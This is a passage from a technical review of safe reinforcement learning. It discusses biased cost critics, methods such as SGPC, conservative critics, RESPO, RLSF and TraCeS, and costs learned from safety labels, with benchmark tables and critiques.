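These errors tend to be underestimates, which Gao, Ding and colleagues attribute to the search for low-cost actions in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025). Suppose two actions each have a true future cost of 10, and the critic's errors on them are independent and equally likely to be +2 or −2. The lower estimate is 8 three-quarters of the time and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. A policy that minimises predicted cost favours such underestimates, and bootstrapping spreads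 them. Gao and colleagues compared critics' predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics consistently underestimated the cost, both with CPO and with PID control of the multiplier.

The error can also grow without limit. In the SAC baseline from *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, the critic's predictions reached about −800, although the possible range was 0 to 100, and the agent's return collapsed. The policy was minimising a prediction with no lower bound. Restricting predictions to nonnegative values fixed the divergence, but a restricted critic can still predict zero in a dangerous state.

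Rare violations make the critic's training data uneven. If a violation occurs once in 1,000 steps, about 77 percent of random batches of 256 steps contain none. The critic therefore learns from a long series of zero costs, with an occasional large correction.

Off-policy algorithms add a difficulty because they train on a replay buffer, a store of past steps. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the buffer holds a million steps and four of the tasks last exactly a million, so the first episodes are still in it when training ends. If the cost function is fixed, the old steps still record costs accurately, but their states and actions come from earlier policies. The critic may therefore have to extrapolate to the current policy's actions, and averaging its predictions over replayed states does not give the current policy's cost return. With a co-trained cost, the stored costs also go out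 of date unless the new model rescores them.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, blame underestimated costs for the poor safety record of off-policy methods. Their algorithm trains several critics to predict the distribution of future cost, pools their predictions and discards the lowest ones, which raises the estimate by an amount the designer can adjust. They acknowledge that the algorithm can't effectively control the safety cost incurred while collecting data when the critics are still unreliable, especially early in training.

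### Searching for a nearby safer action

Liu and colleagues' Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint (SGPC) addresses oscillation near the limit in off-policy training. They suggest that the reward critic may contribute to this oscillation, along with the usual rise and fall of the multiplier. The critic has learned mostly from behaviour outside or near the limit, so it may be unreliable for policies that stay within it.

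SGPC adds a small search to each policy update. For each replayed state, it takes the policy's action $a$, generates random changes to it, and picks the change that minimises

$$0.1\,\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1+\big(Q_c(s,a+\Delta a)-\hat g_c-d\big)_+$$

where $\hat g_c$ is a correction for the critic's error. No change is always one of the options. A change of total size 0.2 adds 0.02 to the first term, so it wins over no change only if it lowers the predicted excess by more than 0.02. The default is 16 candidates for velocity tasks and 64 for navigation.

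Half of the policy's loss is the usual loss. The other half evaluates reward and cost at the safer action and adds a penalty $\mu\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1$ that pulls the policy toward that action. The weight $\mu$ grows whenever the search finds an improvement and never falls. If the policy crosses the limit again, the penalty returns at its full weight, whereas $\lambda$ may have dropped. The search affects only training, and the agent still executes the policy's original action.

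The correction $\hat g_c$ is the critic's average prediction on a replayed batch minus the average discounted cost of the current epoch's episodes. If the critic predicts 29 and the episodes average 24, $\hat g_c$ is 5, and subtracting it brings the average prediction below the limit. If the critic predicts 24 and the episodes average 29, $\hat g_c$ is −5. Subtracting it raises the average prediction above the limit, so the search starts correcting a policy whose predicted cost was within the limit.

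The correction assumes that the critic's error is about the same everywhere. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two averages cover different states and different lengths of remaining time, so they call the correction a heuristic, not an unbiased estimate. For example, if replayed states have a true average future cost of 29 while new episodes average 24, the formula subtracts 5 from the predictions of an accurate critic. The published update for $\lambda$ doesn't include the correction, and it evaluates the cost at the safer action, which the agent doesn't execute. The equations also compare discounted predictions with $d$, but the paper mentions no conversion from the limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Without one, the search would apply a much looser limit.

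SGPC lowered SAC-Lag's average cost on all eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and raised its reward on five. The table shows means and standard deviations over 100 test episodes for each of five seeds, with a cost limit of 25.

| Task | Reward, SAC-Lag | Reward, with SGPC | Cost, SAC-Lag | Cost, with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,331 ± 1,789 | 2,886 ± 96 | 22.1 ± 32.9 | 7.0 ± 8.7 |
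| Walker, speed limit | 921 ± 536 | 2,831 ± 111 | 27.1 ± 36.9 | 1.5 ± 3.1 |
| Point robot, goal | 20.6 ± 10.3 | 25.6 ± 1.4 | 21.3 ± 24.4 | 12.6 ± 16.7 |
| Car, goal | 34.8 ± 4.4 | 31.8 ± 4.5 | 25.9 ± 25.5 | 13.0 ± 18.5 |
| Point robot, button | 32.6 ± 4.8 | 29.4 ± 9.2 | 26.9 ± 46.7 | 14.4 ± 19.6 |

The large gains for the ant and the walker come partly from a weak baseline. With TD3, another off-policy algorithm, SGPC lowered cost on seven of the eight tasks but also lowered reward on seven, by 1 to 25 percent. These results are probably a better guide to how much reward is lost for the extra safety. On most tasks the average cost was far below the limit, so some of the steadiness comes from the policy being more cautious than the limit requires.

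The goal task with the Point robot raises doubts about how robust the method is. Liu and colleagues tried five other combinations of search range and number of candidates with SAC, and four gave an average reward between 19 and 20 with a standard deviation of about 10. This suggests that one of the five seeds failed in each of these four. Plain SAC-Lag shows the same pattern. Liu and colleagues describe SGPC as relatively insensitive to the search range, which seems too generous for this task.

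SGPC had a clearer advantage on the walker when the limit was only 5. Its reward was 2,601 and its cost 0.08, compared with 578 and 10.4 for SAC-Lag. But on the goal task with the same limit, TD3 with PID control got a higher reward than SAC with SGPC (22.8 against 18.7) and also stayed within the limit.

The ablations suggest that the pull toward safer actions helps. Without the $\mu$ penalty, SAC's reward on the walker fell from 2,831 to 861 and its cost rose from 1.5 to 14.0. None of the ablations removes $\hat g_c$, so they don't show whether correcting the critic helped.

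### Making the critic pessimistic

An older repair makes the critic overestimate danger on purpose. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to predict the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over. They added a term to the usual Bellman loss,

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q_c(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,Q_c(s,a)\Big)$$

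Minimising this term raises the predicted cost of actions the current policy favours and lowers it for recorded actions. If the policy moves toward rarely tried actions, they look more dangerous until the agent gathers data on them.

During data collection, the agent samples up to 100 actions until it finds one whose predicted risk is low enough. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The accompanying theorem bounds the failure probability after each update, and overestimating the expected cost advantage lowers this bound. At $\gamma=0.99$, an overestimate of 0.001 lowers it by 0.1.

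On simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50 percent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better final reward. However, reward rose more slowly with stricter failure thresholds. Failures occurred even with a threshold of zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training and needed examples of failure to learn from. The failure rate fell below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes.

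Pessimism can also make the critic's slope less accurate. If the predicted cost is high everywhere, the policy gets little information about which direction is safer. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) compared the slope of each critic's predictions with the true slope on a task where a car drives to goals among many hazards. The mean squared error was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for a conservative critic and 0.10 for their own critic.

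Their critic applies more pessimism where it is uncertain, and doubles the weight where the predicted cost is above the batch average. It measures uncertainty by how strongly a replayed step could change the critic's weights. After each update, the algorithm selects the steps where the critic is most uncertain and trains it toward costs interpolated from similar steps where it is more confident. The algorithm also limits how far this training can move the critic's predictions.

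The effect on reward and cost was more mixed:

| Task (limit) | Ordinary critic, reward / cost | Conservative critic, reward / cost | Uncertainty-aware critic, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, harder goal task (5) | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Car, button (5) | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Car, harder button task (5) | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
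| Cheetah, speed limit (0.1) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic earned the most reward on all three car tasks in the table, but its average cost was above the limit in every row. The paper's reported reduction of about 40 percent in violations seems to match the improvement over an unconstrained agent on the button tasks, not over another safety critic. The interpolation step made costs lower and less variable, but on the cheetah task it also reduced reward by 43 percent, from 6.64 to 3.76.

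Gao and colleagues store unsafe states from the previous policy's episodes and make the critic more pessimistic only about new states that resemble them, by adding an extra cost to those states. The weight on this extra cost rises when the critic underestimates the measured cost and falls when it overestimates it. They report far fewer violations with reward comparable to the baselines. Because the stored states change with the policy, a cost function that would otherwise be fixed changes during training. To prove that the critic still converges, they multiply the weight by a factor that shrinks with each update, which gradually removes the extra cost.

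### Scaling the reward by predicted cost

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, drop the multiplier and instead multiply the reward by a weight that depends on the critic. If $C_t$ is the cost so far in the episode, the weight is

$$f=\frac{b^d}{b^d-1}\Big(1-b^{\,C_t+Q_c(s,a)-d}\Big)$$

With the paper's settings of $b=3$ and $d=25$, the weight is almost 1 when the estimated total cost is 20, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −80 at 29.

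The algorithm has no accumulated penalty that could overshoot, but a critic error near the limit has a huge effect. If the true total is 24 and the critic's prediction brings the estimate to 29, the algorithm multiplies the reward by −80 instead of 0.67. The formula also assumes positive rewards. If an agent gets a negative reward for moving away from its goal, the formula would turn that penalty into a large bonus once the estimated cost exceeded the limit.

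To keep the critic from overestimating, Zhang and Guo clip its prediction between 0 and $d$ when computing the weight and add 0.1 times the squared prediction to its loss. A critic that minimises this loss exactly divides each target by 1.1, which lowers the effective discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9. This shortens its horizon from about 100 steps to 10, and for a constant cost per step it predicts only one-eleventh of the true future cost.

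A shorter horizon is easier to learn, which may be why the penalty made training steadier. Without the penalty, cost converged more slowly on the easier of two goal tasks, and both reward and cost varied more on the harder one. Reward was also lower for much of training but reached a similar level by the end.

The agent starts with a cost limit of 50, which falls to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million steps. Without this relaxed start, reward on the harder task was much lower and varied more between runs. In six Safety Gym tasks with three runs each, the complete method kept costs close to the limit and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian. Raising $b$ to 4 enforced the limit better but slightly lowered reward. The method's main safety drawback is early in training, when the relaxed limit permits up to twice as many violations.

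### Estimating whether a violation is avoidable

A high predicted cost can mean that the policy chooses unsafe actions or that the agent is already in trouble. Suppose a car is skidding toward a wall and no action can prevent a collision. If the cost limit is zero, no policy can meet it, so an ordinary multiplier keeps rising, and the growing penalty also discourages useful driving elsewhere.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two cases with a reachability estimate. It is the probability $p(s)$ that even the safest policy will eventually commit a violation from state $s$. Their algorithm, RESPO, minimises

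$$\big(-V^\pi(s)+\lambda V_c^\pi(s)\big)\big(1-p(s)\big)+V_c^\pi(s)\,p(s)$$

When a violation is avoidable, $p$ is near 0, and the policy maximises reward subject to a cost limit of zero. When a violation is certain, $p$ is 1, and the policy is trained only to reduce future cost. The multiplier update also includes the factor $1-p(s)$, so unavoidable violations don't increase the multiplier.

The algorithm trains $p(s)$ toward 1 in unsafe states and toward $\gamma p(s')$ elsewhere, where $s'$ is the next state. The discount makes distant dangers look more avoidable than they are. For example, at $\gamma=0.99$, a violation that is certain to happen in 50 steps gives $p=0.61$.

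The reachability estimate is supposed to describe the safest policy, but its data come from the current one. Ganai and colleagues handle this by updating each component at a different speed. The reward and cost critics update fastest, followed in order by the policy, the reachability estimate and the multiplier. For finite problems, they prove that the policy converges to a local optimum if the step sizes shrink at suitably different rates.

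In their experiments, making the reachability estimate learn ten times faster or slower cut reward by about half, with little change in cost. At a hundred times faster or slower, reward was close to zero. If the estimate learns too quickly, it describes the current policy, so a state can look hopeless even though a safer policy could handle it. If it learns too slowly, the multiplier becomes very large before the estimate is useful.

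With the intended speeds, RESPO generally earned the most reward of the safe methods over five seeds, and it had no violations on a running task with the simulated cheetah. On a button task, another reachability method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. On a drone task, PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than RESPO, but its safety cost was much higher. When Ganai and colleagues gave PPO-Lagrangian a cost limit of zero, it had few violations but earned almost no reward, because the multiplier quickly grew too large.

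## Costs learned from labels on the agent's own behaviour

Cost critics learn to predict a cost that someone has already defined. If nobody can write the cost down, a person can still watch some of the agent's episodes and judge whether they were safe. A model learns a cost from those judgements, and the agent trains to keep that cost low. The agent's behaviour determines which episodes people can judge, so every policy update also changes the data for the next cost model.

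Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, introduced an algorithm called Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which runs this loop on simulated robots and cars. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy runs for a fixed number of episodes.
2. An evaluator looks at some of them, cut into segments of $k$ steps, and marks a segment unsafe if the agent entered an unsafe state at any point in it. The labels join a buffer of earlier ones.
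3. A classifier trains on the buffer to estimate how likely each state-action pair is to be safe. Pairs with a probability below one half get a cost of 1, and all others get 0.
4. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using these learned costs.

The designer still has to supply the cost limit. In the experiments, the evaluator is a script that reads the simulator's true cost, so the labels contain no mistakes.

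### From segment labels to state costs

A label covers a whole segment, but the policy update needs a cost for every step. Let $p_t$ be the classifier's probability that step $t$ is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is $\prod_t p_t$. The exact likelihood gives a loss of $-\log\prod_t p_t$ for a safe segment and $-\log(1-\prod_t p_t)$ for an unsafe one.

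This fails numerically on long segments. Suppose a segment has 500 steps and an untrained classifier gives each of them 0.5. The product is about $3\times10^{-151}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss on an unsafe segment is then also zero, and the classifier learns nothing from it. Safe segments still have a large gradient, which pushes every $p_t$ toward 1. If the product rounds to 1, the loss on an unsafe segment becomes $-\log 0$, which is infinite. Chirra and colleagues trained on the exact loss for a few steps and found that the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

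The surrogate loss replaces $1-\prod_t p_t$ with $\prod_t(1-p_t)$. Each step then gets its segment's label, so the problem becomes ordinary classification with some wrong labels. The gradients stayed stable. The surrogate is never smaller than the exact loss, so a low surrogate loss guarantees a low exact loss, but it can be much larger. For example, an unsafe segment might have 499 harmless steps, each rated $p_t = 0.99$, and one dangerous step rated $p_t = 0.01$. The classifier is almost perfect and its exact loss is below 0.0001, but its surrogate loss is about 2,300.

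The classifier that minimises the surrogate gives each state-action pair a safety probability of

$$p^*=\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ are how often the pair appears in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF's cost therefore depends on how often a state turns up in the same segment as danger, and this depends on the policy.

### A harmless state that changes its label

The cost RLSF assigns to a state can change as the robot improves, even if the environment and the evaluator's standard stay the same. For example, a patch of floor beside a hazard may be harmless, but early in training the robot often runs into the hazard just before or after crossing it. If the labelled data contain 100 visits to the patch, 30 in safe segments and 70 in unsafe ones, the safe share is 0.30 and RLSF gives the patch a cost of 1. If the robot then improves and makes another 200 labelled visits, all in safe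 segments, the safe share rises to 230 out of 300, or 0.77, and the cost falls to 0.

The share rises gradually, but the cost drops from 1 to 0 on the 40th of those safe visits. If the robot spends 50 steps of every episode on the patch, its learned cost per episode falls by 50, twice the usual limit of 25. The multiplier, which had been rising to drive the robot off the patch, is now much too high.

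A growing buffer makes such flips rarer. Once it holds 10,000 visits to a state, another 200 can move the share by at most two percentage points, so only states with a share close to one half can still flip. The averaged estimates in the earlier retraining example settled for much the same reason.

However, the correction requires the robot to make those 200 visits, and a cost of 1 discourages them. Chirra and colleagues point out that when the model underestimates a danger, the policy goes there and new labels correct the mistake, but an overestimate persists because the policy stays away. They found that policies became too cautious when the buffer kept only 100,000 steps, about two rounds of data, and they suspect that this feedback loop and the loss of old labels both contributed. Training can therefore fail without oscillating, by settling smoothly on a policy that avoids safe ground.

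### Why segment labels overstate the cost

For a fixed policy, Chirra and colleagues work out exactly how far the ideal surrogate solution overstates the cost return:

$$J_{\hat c}(\pi)-J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\big[(s_t,a_t)\text{ is safe and }d_b(s_t,a_t)>d_g(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big]$$

The learned cost is never lower than the true cost. A truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so its share is zero and its learned cost is always 1. The only possible error is to assign a cost to a harmless state. Any policy that meets the limit under the learned cost therefore also meets it under the true cost.

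The guarantee holds only if every label is correct, every state-action pair has labelled data, and the classifier reproduces the shares exactly. A neural network can assign zero cost to a dangerous region that no labelled episode has visited.

The size of the overestimate depends heavily on the segment length $k$. Suppose each step has a 2.5 percent chance of being unsafe, independent of the others, which is the rate that a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps allows. A safe step lies in a safe segment only if the other $k-1$ steps are also safe, which has probability $0.975^{\,k-1}$. This falls below one half when $k$ reaches 29, and RLSF would then assign a cost to every state in the arena. Real accidents come in clusters, so longer segments can work on some tasks. Chirra and colleagues used whole episodes only on tasks with a limit of zero, where a successful policy produces mostly safe episodes.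 On the goal and push tasks they used single-step segments, which remove the bias but require labelling every state. They did the same in their driving simulator, where an untrained policy was so dangerous that the evaluator would have marked every long segment unsafe.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, tested RLSF on the goal task with whole-trajectory feedback and a cost limit of 20. At the end of training, the policy's true cost was only 8.2, but its learned cost was 89.5. Because the learned cost was more than four times the limit, the multiplier would have kept rising. The return was 5.78, compared with 23.50 for PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. In the original experiments, which used single-step segments and a looser limit of 40, RLSF earned 24.65. The classifier's accuracy was little help in detecting this problem.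 It was 83 percent, compared with 85 to 87 percent for two other learned costs whose policies earned about four times as much.

Adding a constant to the cost limit can offset the bias, and Chirra and colleagues found that this raised the return on a task where a car drives in circles. But the constant needs tuning, and the right value changes during training because the bias is an average over the states the current policy visits.

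Theory also favours short segments. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learns rewards from a thumbs up or down on each segment, where the chance of a thumbs up is a sigmoid of the segment's total reward. Its upper bound on the reward lost while learning includes a factor that grows as $e^{L r_{\max}/2}$, where $L$ is the segment length and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward per step. With $r_{\max}=1$, this factor is about 22,000 for segments of 20 steps and 150 for segments of 10. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth, because long segments can have extreme totals, where the sigmoid is flat and the label is nearly always the same whatever the agent does. If the evaluator reports the total instead, shorter segments hardly help. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback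 under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same exponential dependence when the agent generalises across states through a fixed set of features. Both results concern rewards, and their labels follow a different rule from RLSF's, so they support RLSF's choice of short segments only by analogy.

### Choosing which episodes to label

RLSF reduces the evaluator's work by requesting labels only for unfamiliar episodes. It converts each state into a short binary code, so that similar states usually share a code, and counts how often each code has appeared in the labelled data. A state is novel if its code has never appeared. An episode goes to the evaluator if it contains at least a set number of novel states.

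Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with random selection and with choosing the episodes where the classifier was least certain. Novelty sampling gave the best results over three seeds with about 1,950 queries, while the other methods were allowed up to 2,000. It also makes training more stable in its later stages. As the policy reaches fewer new states, it triggers fewer queries and the cost model has little new to learn, so a co-trained cost gradually becomes close to a frozen one.

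The rule selects for states without labels, though, and the patch of floor beside the hazard already has 100 labels. Safe crossings of that patch enter the buffer only when the rest of the episode contains enough new states. Novelty sampling could therefore stop the cost model from updating before it has corrected the mistake.

Labelling also still takes a lot of work. On the circle task with the simplest robot, the evaluator judged about 890 whole episodes, which a patient person could do. On the goal task, it gave nearly 8 million labels, one for each of the 1,000 steps in about 7,900 episodes.

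### RLSF against a known cost

On seven of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF reached about 80 percent of the return of PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost. The comparison is biased against RLSF because Chirra and colleagues compared its mean over six seeds with the known-cost baseline's best single seed, which they used as an upper bound. On the simulated cheetah, for example, RLSF's return was 2,113 ± 161 and the baseline's best run scored 2,787.

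A single best run has no spread, so the table can't show whether learning the cost made training more variable. The spreads reported for RLSF are standard errors, which are smaller than the standard deviations across runs. With six seeds, a standard error of 161 means a standard deviation of about 395.

In a smaller experiment, Chirra and colleagues froze the cost model learned while training the Point robot and used it to train the four-legged Doggo from scratch. The model's only inputs were task-related readings, such as the distance to obstacles, so it didn't depend on the robot's body. The table gives means and standard errors over three seeds for both sides of the comparison.

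| Task | Return, true cost | Return, frozen learned cost | Safety, true cost | Safety, frozen learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doggo Circle | 2.69 ± 0.24 | 2.00 ± 0.27 | 0.63 ± 0.09% violations | 0.18 ± 0.05% violations |
| Doggo Goal (limit 40) | 1.45 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.26 | cost 40.86 ± 4.80 | cost 37.31 ± 6.77 |

On the circle task, the return was a quarter lower with the frozen cost and there were fewer violations, as one would expect from a cost that overstates danger. On the goal task, the differences are within the noise, although the return varied about four times as much between seeds. These results lend some support to Ray and colleagues' hunch that learned costs transfer, but only the robot changed, not the task. The experiment also didn't include a Doggo trained with a cost that kept updating, so it can't separate the effect of freezing the cost from the effect of learning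 it.

### Learning from verdicts with an unknown limit

RLSF requires a known cost limit and an evaluator that notices every unsafe state. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) removes both requirements. Its evaluator only labels whether an episode is still acceptable at a few checkpoints, using a standard that is not given to the algorithm. An episode that fails at one checkpoint also fails at all later ones.

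A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the episode, outputs a factor $P_t$ between 0 and 1 at every step. The product of the factors so far is the estimated probability that the episode is still acceptable. If this probability is 0.95 at step 20 and 0.19 at step 40, the factors in between multiply to 0.2, and the network should place the drop at the steps that best distinguish failed episodes from acceptable ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives a per-step surrogate cost:

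$$\hat c_t=-\log P_t$$

A step that leaves the probability unchanged has a cost of 0, and a step that halves it has a cost of 0.69. The 20 steps in the example have a total cost of 1.61.

Low and colleagues fit the factors by exact likelihood, although RLSF's exact likelihood, which also uses a product over steps, had failed on long segments. They sum logarithms and keep every $\log P_t$ at or above −7. The checkpoints probably help as well, because they provide a label every 20 steps on the tasks with long episodes, so the network also learns from many short products.

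The policy should produce acceptable episodes at least a fraction $d$ of the time, and they set $d=0.9$. If $\hat p_\tau$ is the network's final probability for episode $\tau$, the requirement is $\mathbb{E}[\hat p_\tau]\ge d$. A CMDP needs a limit on a sum of costs instead. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, provides one:

$$\log\mathbb{E}[\hat p_\tau]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\log\hat p_\tau]=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\hat c_t\Big]$$

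If the expected surrogate cost is at most $-\log 0.9$ (about 0.105), the original requirement holds. PPO-Lagrangian can then enforce this limit as usual.

The surrogate limit is stricter than the original one, by an amount that depends on how confident the network is. Suppose the network gives every good episode a probability of 1 and every bad one 0.01. A bad episode then has a cost of 4.6, so the surrogate limit allows only 2.3 percent of episodes to be bad, compared with about 10 percent under the original requirement. If retraining makes the network more confident and lowers the probability for bad episodes to 0.001, the surrogate limit allows only 1.5 percent, even though neither the policy nor the evaluator's standard has changed.

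Low and colleagues bound the gap between the two sides of the inequality by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_\tau)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the lowest probability an episode can receive. They expect the variance, and with it the gap, to shrink as training progresses. But the bound is too loose to be a practical check. With 5 percent bad episodes scored at 0.01, the actual gap is 0.18 and the bound is 233. Over 1,000 steps the floor of −7 allows $\epsilon$ to be as low as $e^{-7000}$, and the bound is then meaningless. They acknowledge that it is loose for long episodes and point out that the inequality itself errs on the side of caution. That is true if the network's probabilities are accurate for the current policy.

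TraCeS keeps collecting labels as the policy shifts so that its cost predictions stay accurate. It selects the episodes whose predicted cost is most uncertain relative to its mean, adds their labels to the buffer, and retrains the network on old and new data together once it has at least 20 new episodes. The policy and the cost critic also receive the network's running summary as an input, so retraining can change the policy's observations as well as the costs assigned to its behaviour.

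### How steadily TraCeS trains

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 tasks with eight seeds and a true cost limit of 25, which they did not give to the method. Its mean cost was below the limit on all 12 tasks. The table shows reward, then cost, for four of them, with standard deviations in brackets. The simple baseline learns a cost for each step and a threshold from the same kind of labels.

| Task | Known cost, PPO-Lagrangian | Simple learned baseline | RLSF | TraCeS |
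|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 (53) / 2.1 (1.2) | 2,624 (265) / 99.7 (74.5) | 2,469 (177) / 0.5 (0.9) | 2,373 (273) / 22.4 (5.3) |
| Hopper | 1,046 (345) / 29.1 (36.2) | 1,620 (140) / 284.2 (289.2) | 1,578 (42) / 20.4 (44.2) | 1,611 (49) / 17.1 (4.7) |
| Walker | 2,682 (333) / 10.3 (5.5) | 2,491 (478) / 16.7 (9.1) | 2,798 (122) / 0.3 (0.3) | 2,211 (182) / 24.1 (3.9) |
| Car, circle | 18.3 (0.4) / 23.5 (5.9) | 18.0 (0.5) / 28.2 (11.7) | 14.3 (2.2) / 33.8 (41.7) | 17.4 (0.9) / 11.3 (8.0) |

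The hopper is the most surprising case. With the true cost, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on average and its cost varied widely between seeds, while TraCeS, using the same policy algorithm, had a standard deviation of only 4.7. PID control with the true cost also did well, at 12.7 (7.6), so the multiplier probably caused PPO-Lagrangian's problems.

On HalfCheetah, TraCeS used ten times as much of the cost allowance as the known-cost agent and still earned 21 percent less reward. It stayed within the limit, but its learned cost was evidently a poor guide to which fast movements were allowed. It earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost on 11 of the 12 tasks.

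Low and colleagues suggest that the simple baseline failed because the labels don't determine its cost function. Adding 0.01 to the cost of every step in a 1,000-step episode and 10 to the threshold leaves every predicted label the same. But it changes the policy's constraint, because their published constraint discounts the costs, while the label predictions use the undiscounted sum. At $\gamma=0.99$ the extra cost adds up to only 1, so the constraint becomes looser by 9.

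RLSF's results in this table come from labels it wasn't designed for. The evaluator accepted an episode until its total cost passed 25, so an unsafe state could appear in an accepted segment, and RLSF's overestimation guarantee no longer applied. The cost of 33.8 (41.7) on the car task is therefore weak evidence against RLSF when it uses its own labelling rule.

Low and colleagues emphasise that labelling the most uncertain episodes made training more stable than labelling random ones, but this did not hold on every task. With only 1,000 labelled episodes, the hopper's cost was 18.0 (4.7) with the most uncertain episodes and 31.1 (22.7) with random ones, and they report that random choice often led to oscillation or late compliance. On all four circle tasks, however, random choice gave a smaller spread in cost. For the car on the harder circle task, the spread was 7.2 with random choice and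 17.6 with the most uncertain episodes.

In the main experiments, the network trained on existing labelled data before the loop began. Starting the network from random weights on four tasks kept mean costs below the limit but made rewards noisier, with the standard deviation of the simulated ant's reward rising from 12 to 201. Removing the checkpoints and labelling only the end of each episode was riskier. HalfCheetah's cost rose to 50.8 (51.6) even with 5,000 labelled episodes, although the ant's stayed at 16.6 (6.7).

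Wrong labels harmed TraCeS more than its paper's claim of robustness to moderate noise suggests. With 1,000 labelled episodes, flipping 5 percent of the labels raised the hopper's cost from 18.0 (4.7) to 33.9 (20.6), and flipping 20 percent raised it to 49.0 (55.2). Costs on the other three tasks stayed below the limit at noise rates up to 10 percent.

In the only experiment with a human evaluator, a person labelled 100 episodes per seed according to whether the cheetah fell over within 150 steps, and the agents trained on this signal alone, without reward. The final test used ten episodes for each of three seeds. TraCeS had no fall in 20 of the 30 episodes (66.7 percent), against 15 (50.0 percent) for RLSF and 10 (33.3 percent) for the simple baseline.

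### Freezing the cost or continuing to update it

Li and colleagues compared a frozen cost model with one that kept learning during policy training, a comparison missing from RLSF's transfer test. Both versions learn from safe or unsafe labels and from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. The frozen version was trained on 18,000 queries, while the other continued to learn from another 2,000 queries about the agent's latest behaviour. They report results over five seeds.

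| Task (limit) | Return, frozen | Return, updated | True cost, frozen | True cost, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 24.79 ± 1.75 | 23.41 ± 1.08 | 22.70 ± 0.84 | 18.50 ± 2.03 |
| Push (35) | 3.77 ± 0.67 | 3.20 ± 0.38 | 37.48 ± 5.00 | 34.86 ± 3.13 |

Updating brought the true cost below the limit on both tasks and cost some return. It had no consistent effect on the spread. On the goal task the frozen cost gave steadier safety, and on the push task the updated one did. (The frozen version's two spreads on the push task are identical to those published for the known-cost agent, so they may be a copying error.)

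The frozen model also had unusually good training data. Its trajectories came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent that had learned with the true cost, so they probably covered much of the behaviour of a good policy near the limit. Engineers who don't know the true cost have no such agent, and a frozen model would probably do worse for them.

Li and colleagues also prove that their loop converges to a locally optimal policy if the cost model learns much faster than the policy, and the policy much faster than the multiplier. The proof treats the policy update as steady descent on a single function. This seems to skip a step, because where the cost model settles can depend on the policy, and then the combined update may not be the gradient of any single function.

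When the dataset is fixed, the labels don't change as the policy learns. In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) start from recorded episodes in which a supervisor signalled stop at the first unsafe step. They spread each signal over the steps of its episode while preserving the episode's total, and prove that this leaves the set of permitted policies unchanged. On highway driving and robotic manipulation, the resulting policies had much lower violation rates than policies trained directly on the sparse signals. However, because the new policy never adds to the data, it can't collect evidence against a mistaken label.

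An agent can keep collecting labels without such flips. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that asks the evaluator about individual state-action pairs and keeps every candidate safety rule that agrees with all the answers so far. The agent may take an action only if it is safe under all the remaining rules. Each new answer can only remove rules, so an action that was once permitted stays permitted. SABRE sends the agent to states where the remaining rules disagree. It holds the set of permitted policies fixed during each phase of data collection, because the usual bounds on the number of labels assume that the data distribution doesn't change.

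SABRE never takes an unsafe action, even during training, provided that the labels are error-free, the set of candidate rules contains the true one, and it starts with a policy known to be safe. Its guarantee of a near-optimal policy also requires a reinforcement learning algorithm that provably comes close to the best policy for any reward. Deep networks don't meet this condition, and in 2024 Chirra and colleagues noted that nobody had yet adapted SABRE to complex environments.

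## Costs learned from demonstrations

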